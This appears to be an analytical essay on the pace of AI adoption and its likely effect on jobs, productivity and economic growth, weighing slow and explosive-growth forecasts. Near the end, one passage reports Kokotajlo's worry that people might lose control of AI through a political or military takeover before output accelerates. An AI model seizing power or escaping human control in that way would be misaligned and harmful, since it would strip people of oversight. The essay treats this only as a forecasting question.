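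These figures allow a rough comparison with electric motors, whose spread Devine measured as a share of factory power rather than a share of factories. If 45 per cent of workers used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, AI would be involved in about 1.7 per cent of working hours. Motors' share of factory power passed that level in the 1890s, so AI at work would be at about the same stage by intensity of use, although a far larger share of workers has already tried AI.

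The 1.7 per cent figure could be too high or too low, because executives may use AI more or less than their staff. It also counts only time spent at the screen, so it leaves out work done by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In software development especially, a few minutes of instructions can start hours of work.

Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census Bureau's list, most often sales and marketing. Workers used it mainly for writing and editing. Production and distribution were among the functions least likely to involve AI. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI in May 2026, compared with about 14 per cent of retailers.

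Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. According to Epoch AI, it had 6 million paying customers among 110 million users in January 2024 and 20 million among 500 million in April 2025, so the number of payers more than tripled while their share of users fell from 5.5 to 4 per cent. New businesses are starting to pay for AI sooner. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports that 1.6 per cent of the small firms that first appeared in the bank's records in 2023 paid for an AI tool in their first month, compared with 6.5 per cent of those that first appeared in 2025.

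### Countries and schooling

AI use differs greatly between countries. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. In August 2025 Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The data cover only one company's product, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or local alternatives, so the gap in overall AI use could be much smaller.

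The gap in generative AI use between people with more and less schooling is smaller than it was for the internet, at least in part of Europe. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared the two technologies when total use was the same, instead of when the technologies were the same age. In Spain, for example, 37.9 per cent of people used generative AI in 2025, close to the 36.6 per cent who used the internet in 2003. Across 16 countries, the typical gap between people with high and low education was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet.

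Watanabe could not match countries such as Germany and Sweden, where the internet had already passed AI's level when the data began. Europeans are also better educated than they were twenty years ago. When he accounted for education in the matching, which he could do for only seven or eight countries, AI's advantage fell to 10 or 11 points. The finding that AI has an advantage is fairly secure, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

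### The falling cost of a given result

Gundlach and colleagues, cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year, so the same performance takes a third of the computing. If the price of computing stayed the same and sellers passed on the whole saving, a task that cost $1 would cost 33 cents after one year, 11 cents after two and 4 cents after three. From 1899 to 1948, the real price of electricity fell by two-thirds about every 15 years on average.

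Cheaper AI may attract fewer new users than cheaper electricity did. Small factories did without motors partly because power was expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. Appel and colleagues found that businesses buying direct access to Claude's models used them most for tasks that cost more than average, which suggests that these businesses cared more about what the model could do than about its price. The researchers also suspected that some firms would have to reorganise their data before a model could use it. Lower model prices would not cover that complementary investment, which is similar to redesigning a factory.

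Total AI investment is a poor guide to how much of this redesign is happening. Esposito and Zhang cite the rise in American private AI investment, from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, as evidence that complementary investment is growing. But those figures cover money going into AI companies and leave out what a hospital or an insurer spends on retraining its staff.

### Small effects on jobs and productivity

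Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the American evidence, mostly in June 2026. They conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and total productivity have been small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Data centre construction has had a clearer effect, raising the prices of memory chips and other components enough to add to inflation.

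Light use is enough to explain the small effect on productivity. If AI saves half an hour for every hour people spend using it, and it is involved in 1.7 per cent of working hours, it saves about 0.85 per cent of them. Spread over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, that adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is well within the normal variation.

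Firms report few changes from AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a Census question about how AI had affected a business's total employment over six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and 95.7 per cent no change. These percentages probably cover only firms that use AI, because two years earlier 5.4 per cent reported a change when only about 5 per cent of all firms were using it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

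Studies of particular groups have found different effects. Esposito and Zhang cite Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who used Danish records to rule out effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 per cent two years after adoption. They also cite Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Both findings could hold if employers have mainly responded by hiring fewer beginners, because the Danish study followed people who already had jobs.

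### What payrolls can rule out

Esposito and Zhang used a model of the economy to ask how quickly a gain from AI could have arrived without showing up in payrolls. In the model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing plus human checking costs less than doing the task by hand. AI then becomes 50 per cent more efficient in its use of computing, and starting a new project takes 25 per cent less of the founder's effort. Firms need fewer hours of work to make their existing products, but they hire again as they sell more and new products come to market.

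The result depends on how fast existing products can expand. A firm that answers customers' questions in half the time does not immediately get twice as many customers. Esposito and Zhang assume that output takes about three and a half years to close half the gap to its new level. The table shows how far total paid hours fall at their lowest point.

| How the efficiency gain arrives | How existing products expand | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours back to normal after |
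|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Immediately | 0.07% | 4.1 years |
| All at once | Gradually | 4.58% | 3.0 years |
| Over seven years | Gradually | 0.23% | 6.8 years |

In the last case, the gain follows an S-shaped curve and is half complete after 3.6 years. The fall is about a twentieth as large because firms expand and create new products while the savings are still growing, so they add back nearly as many hours of work as they save.

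The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs. If hours per worker stayed the same, a fall of 4.58 per cent would remove more than 7 million of them at once, and payrolls show no such drop. A fall of 0.23 per cent would remove about 370,000 over nearly four years, or roughly 8,000 a month. The official estimate of the monthly change in jobs has a margin of error of more than 100,000, and the period includes the recovery from the pandemic. Payrolls would therefore look the same whether AI had spread slowly or had no effect on employment.

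Comparisons between industries are also inconclusive. Esposito and Zhang studied 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026. Where workers' tasks were one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average, existing workplaces lost an extra 1.1 per cent of their 2019 employment, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The true difference could plausibly range from an extra loss of nearly 5 per cent to a gain of more than 2 per cent.

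The payroll data rule out only a gain that was sudden, large and slow to create new sales, which is less than Esposito and Zhang claim when they write that the data reject a sudden arrival. They chose the size of the gain themselves, and if the effect is roughly proportional, a sudden gain one-twentieth as large would also cut hours by only about 0.2 per cent and go unnoticed. Even a large sudden gain leaves almost no trace if firms can expand at once, as the first row of the table shows.

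Esposito and Zhang take seven years as the observed pace because they count from GPT-2 in 2019 rather than from ChatGPT. If the efficiency gain had spread over two years, hours would have fallen by 1.1 to 1.9 per cent with existing products expanding at the assumed pace or more slowly, and they argue that payrolls would have stalled visibly. A third of workers were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, but most used it too little for the efficiency gain to have spread as fast as adoption. This light use is a better argument for the seven-year pace than the date of GPT-2.

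Payroll data also show losses sooner than gains. A person who leaves a job to build a product with AI disappears from the payroll immediately and reappears only after hiring someone or taking a salary. Esposito and Zhang calculate that if such work took an average of one to three years to enter the statistics, a true fall of 0.23 per cent would look like a fall of 0.6 to 1.0 per cent.

They expect a real effect to appear first within occupations, in the hiring of beginners for exposed jobs, and later in the totals for whole industries. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that repeats the Brynjolfsson study every month using online career profiles, put the gap at 20 per cent for the youngest workers and 7 per cent for workers of all ages in August 2026. That is the order they predicted, although online profiles cover some occupations much better than others.

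## Can these cases predict how fast AI will change the economy?

Four years after ChatGPT's release, people still use AI lightly and its effects on output are small, which is compatible with very different growth forecasts. American growth is now about 2 per cent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but suggest 4 to 5 per cent a year as a reasonable baseline for economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a New York Times interview of 12 February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 per cent. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, described 10 to 20 per cent as plausible, according to *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*.

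Compounding makes the gap between these forecasts larger than it looks. Moll and Imas point out that over 15 years, growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles the economy, while 16.6 per cent makes it ten times as large. Growth is also unlikely to speed up overnight. If it stayed at 2 per cent for five years, it would have to average 6.1 per cent over the next ten to double the economy by the same date. In AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely*, Matt Clancy calculates that ten years of 20 per cent growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth-century rate.

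### The argument for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI affects the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Before that, companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change.
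3. Many of the limits on these steps lie outside AI systems, so better AI cannot remove them.
4. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to pass through the same steps.

They conclude that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly.

The argument depends most on the claim that better AI cannot remove the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Another of their examples is evidence against the claim. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, so part of the obstacle had been the awkward menu for choosing a model.

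Moll and Imas argue on economic grounds, without relying on the comparison with electricity, that double-digit growth needs five things at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the economy's value. And AI has to automate research well enough for technology to advance explosively.

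A list like this can make fast growth look less likely than it is, because the conditions are not independent. AI that could automate research would probably automate other work quickly too. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance, all five would hold only 8 per cent of the time.

The condition about spending matters most for the arithmetic, because people spend a smaller share of their income on things that become very cheap, so the slow parts of the economy come to dominate it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If each takes half of all work and people want the two in fixed proportions, writing 100 times faster cuts the work needed for the same output from 1 to 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5, or 0.505, so the economy can only about double.

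More generally, if AI makes a share s of the economy 100 times more productive and e is the elasticity of substitution, output rises by a factor of

(s × 100^(e − 1) + 1 − s)^(1/(e − 1))

The table shows the results for fixed proportions (e = 0) and for e = 0.61, the value implied by the default setting in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. The growth rates assume the change takes 15 years and are in addition to growth from other causes.

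| Share of the economy made 100 times more productive | Output, fixed proportions | Added growth per year | Output, elasticity 0.61 | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.5% | 1.6 times | 3.1% |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 4.7% | 4.0 times | 9.6% |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 11.0% | 16.6 times | 20.6% |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 15.9% | 34.9 times | 26.7% |

The same improvement in the same half of the economy adds either 5 or 10 per cent a year, depending on how readily people replace what AI cannot make with what it can. Nobody knows how readily they would do this when the changes are so large. The example also assumes that displaced workers move at once to the other half of the economy, but the dockers and telephone operators did not.

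Some economists expect much less growth. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that output will be about 4 per cent higher by 2040, or roughly 0.3 per cent a year, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). A growth explosion might be detectable only after 2100. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that tasks that resist automation can also hold back research, preventing explosive growth even when AI does nearly everything else.

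### The argument for fast change

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. AI reaches people over networks and devices that they already have.
2. AI can do much of the work of fitting itself into a firm.
3. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, so they skip the redesign that slowed old factories.
4. Partial automation produces extra output and research, which speed up further automation.

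If these hold, AI will change the economy much faster than electricity did.

The existing networks explain why so many people tried chatbots within two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day without changing how they work. Smartphones also spread quickly over existing networks, but American productivity growth was weak during those years.

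The claim that AI can install itself is stronger, because no earlier technology could do so. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that firms adopted computers slowly partly because they had to hire IT staff and security experts, and that sufficiently capable AI could do those jobs. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and share what it learns with every copy of itself. Since firms hire people all the time, he concludes that when they do not use AI for a job, it is usually because AI cannot do it.

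If Patel is right, slow adoption so far is evidence about today's models but not much evidence about better ones. Amodei disagreed, saying that large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months later than start-ups because they have to satisfy lawyers, check security and give every employee access. He expects AI to spread "much faster than previous technologies have, but not infinitely fast". Earlier cases support both men, since better tractors helped win over farmers but a more profitable die would not have won over the cutters in Sialkot.

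Alexander measures the delay as the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than 3 years and a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than 10. He starts from the roughly 20 years that the personal computer took to reach most jobs, and he expects regulation to cause most of any long delay.

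AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, supports the argument about new firms. The group also wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited hospitals and courts that still used decades-old statistical methods, while the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a different survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The figures differ so much that the surveys must be counting different things, and neither measures how many treatments changed.

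Aggressive adopters determine how fast some events happen, but not how fast total output grows. One laboratory that automates its own research could speed up AI progress everywhere. National output, however, includes what every firm produces, and new firms start small. If firms organised around AI produced 5 per cent of output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the whole economy grew by 3 per cent, they would take about ten years to produce half of all output.

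The feedback between automation and growth is the main reason some forecasts go far beyond 10 per cent. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. Davidson argues that for most of the last 10,000 years, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reach a similar view, cautiously concluding that nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, "do not decisively rule out explosive growth".

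A simple case shows what the loop requires. If machines did all the work, the economy would grow at a rate of

share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − yearly wear

Suppose a country invests 20 per cent of its output and its machines lose 5 per cent of their value each year. If a dollar of machines produces 33 cents a year, about what a dollar of capital yields now, growth is 1.7 per cent. If a dollar of machines produces a dollar a year, growth is 15 per cent. Today the yield on each extra dollar falls as machines accumulate, because there are too few workers to use them. Full automation would remove that limit. Moll and Imas agree that textbook theory therefore allows explosive growth, but they doubt that its assumptions will hold in practice.

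Economic growth could speed up well before AI does every task. In Epoch AI's model, growth above 30 per cent requires AI to do only about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. But Epoch's researchers call the results "far too aggressive to be plausible", because the model produces huge accelerations within the first five years even with much stricter bottlenecks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, forecasts growth well below 30 per cent. He is also unsure of the timing. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that a company could go bankrupt if its growth forecast is wrong by a single year.

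Amodei's best evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which rose from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. This shows that demand for AI is growing very fast. But $10 billion is about 0.03 per cent of American GDP, and revenue doesn't measure how much more Anthropic's customers produced.

### How the historical cases were chosen

Accounts of small triggers start from disasters. People remember the Philips fire because it left Ericsson short of phones, and they forget fires that didn't disrupt other companies. A list of the ten most famous factory fires would look the same whether one fire in ten or one in 1,000 halted the plant's customers, so it can't be used to estimate how often a small shock cascades.

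The better evidence includes cases where the shock died out, such as the crowds in Granovetter's imagined city that never rioted and the American banks that survived 2023 despite losses on their bonds. Most small shocks probably stay small, though none of these studies measures how often that happens.

Almost all the fast cases also stopped or repriced something that already existed. They are a reason to expect AI to cause sudden falls in share prices or a sudden software failure like CrowdStrike's. Such events would lower output, which is why Moll and Imas list cyber incidents among the obstacles to fast growth. Growth of 10 per cent would depend on building new capacity, and disruptions such as a ten-minute fire are not a precedent for that.

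Selection affects the slow cases too. The usual comparison covers only steam, electricity and computing, which economists chose after they had succeeded. The lags before their productivity surges also depend on the dates used, so three cases cannot establish a trend. With one set of dates, the lags were about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 26 for computing, each roughly half to two-thirds of the one before. A similar reduction would put AI's surge about 15 years after ChatGPT, in the late 2030s. With another set, the lag grew from 25 years for electricity to 45 for computing.

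Advocates of fast change compare AI with earlier accelerations in economic growth. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Davidson notes that typical growth rates rose from 0.3 to 3 per cent in the Industrial Revolution and expects another tenfold rise, to 30 per cent. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu argues that accelerations this large are close to a historical norm, since farming also sped growth up. He adds that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up. But those countries could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, whereas the richest economies would have to invent theirs. The historical argument also rests on only two accelerations in 10,000 years, an even smaller sample than three technologies.

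*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects can be gradual at first and later diverge from the path of earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of forecasts based only on AI's resemblance to electricity. It doesn't affect the argument about spending, which doesn't depend on that resemblance.

### Doublings of world output

One study avoided choosing individual technologies by looking at total output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a test for whether advanced AI arrives gradually. In a slow "take-off", world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The same ratio applies at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year one.

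For AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts checked estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC. It looked for times when output doubled in n years without ever having doubled before in 4n years or less. It found two, both ancient:

| Period | Time to double | Earlier doubling that would have fitted the pattern |
|---|---|---|
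| 10,000–4,000 BC | 6,000 years | Within 24,000 years |
| 4,000–3,000 BC | 1,000 years | Within 4,000 years |

The earlier one roughly coincides with the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because output had already doubled at intermediate speeds before it. The estimates for prehistory are close to guesswork, and AI Impacts flagged an error in the spreadsheet it used for the search.

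This pattern is weaker evidence for slow change than it first appears. World output doubled in about 15 years during the boom after the Second World War, so a doubling in just under four years would still fit the pattern. That is growth of about 20 per cent a year, the top of Amodei's range. The search is therefore evidence against a jump straight to yearly doublings, which some AI researchers have forecast for the 2030s, but it does not show whether annual growth of 5 or 15 per cent is more likely.

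### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts also examined 37 technological trends for events that clearly brought more than 100 years' worth of progress, judged by the previous trend. It found ten, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin. Another five brought between ten and 100 years' worth. The data are patchy, and the researchers had to judge which trends were clear enough to count.

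Some jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed faster than ships did for years, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI adoption could jump in the same way if firms need AI to be reliable before they use it unsupervised, since years of gradual progress would then affect adoption all at once. A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though AI Impacts describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

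The jumps were mostly in technical performance and did not always have large economic effects. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years, and shipbuilders took some forty years to exceed it on many measures. The first Atlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so long messages travelled faster by ship.

Selection could also bias the number of jumps. AI Impacts found few jumps when it searched for them directly and many more while looking at other trends, which made it think that jumps were more common than it had believed. But the 37 trends were not a random sample, so the rate of ten jumps in 37 trends does not apply to AI.

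### Is output the right thing to measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the search for doublings and later co-wrote AI 2027, thinks forecasters rely too much on output. He is concerned with when people lose control of AI. That could happen before growth speeds up, because a political or military takeover might take less time than building factories and replacing jobs across the world. He cites European conquest as a precedent, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, when world output had barely begun to accelerate.

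One reply is that the acceleration was already visible in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and thought that AI companies' share prices might be better still. Those prices have since been erratic. Nvidia lost nearly half its value in weeks while demand for its chips was strong.

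His objection limits what the forecasts above can show. Output is the natural measure of how far AI has changed the economy, although it responds late. It is a poor warning sign of danger from AI, and slow growth would not mean the danger was small.

### Observations that would separate the two views

In August 2026, Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed the first of three linked bets, with terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if real American GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the earlier peak excludes a rebound from a recession. Moll's side stakes $4 for every $1 from MacAskill's, so the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent.

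Other researchers have proposed earlier signs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, name two events that should make planners revise slow forecasts. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, records both sides' agreement that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that does virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply.

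| What to watch | Threshold | Date | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American GDP per person | 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* |
| Economic growth in rich countries | Above 10%, against a baseline of 4–5% | 2036–41 | Moll and Imas |
| Strong AGI | Developed and in use | About 2035 | Asterisk |
| Software engineering | AI completes projects of several weeks alone | None | Sarma and colleagues |
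| AI research | AI systems do more than half of it | None | Sarma and colleagues |
| Personal assistant | Fairly general, works without special set-up | End of 2026 | *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* |

These tests have gaps. Growth of 12 per cent a year would be within Amodei's range and would prove Moll and Imas wrong, yet Moll would still win his bet. The test for a personal assistant has no measurable threshold, so people can disagree about whether products such as Claude Cowork already meet it. Sarma and colleagues' thresholds are clearer, but AI companies hold most of the information about how much of their research AI does.

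GDP figures probably won't settle the question this decade, because both sides expect little change in them before strong AGI. The joint statement says that the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. At the time, Kokotajlo and his two co-authors put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035. Weak growth in 2028 would fit their forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's equally well.

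AI's abilities have already advanced faster than the signatories of the joint statement expected. They thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by September 2026 OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Moll and Imas cite that result as a sign that an explosion in abilities has begun, but still expect slow growth. Lambert (2026) also mentions the result in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* and expects AI to take about 50 years to spread through society.

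The more useful evidence will come from the delay between AI becoming able to do a job and firms using it for that work. A shorter delay as models improve would support Patel's view that weak models were the main obstacle. If the delay remains long even when models can plainly do the work, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Alexander's definition of the delay could serve as a measure, but people would first have to agree on a test for when AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.
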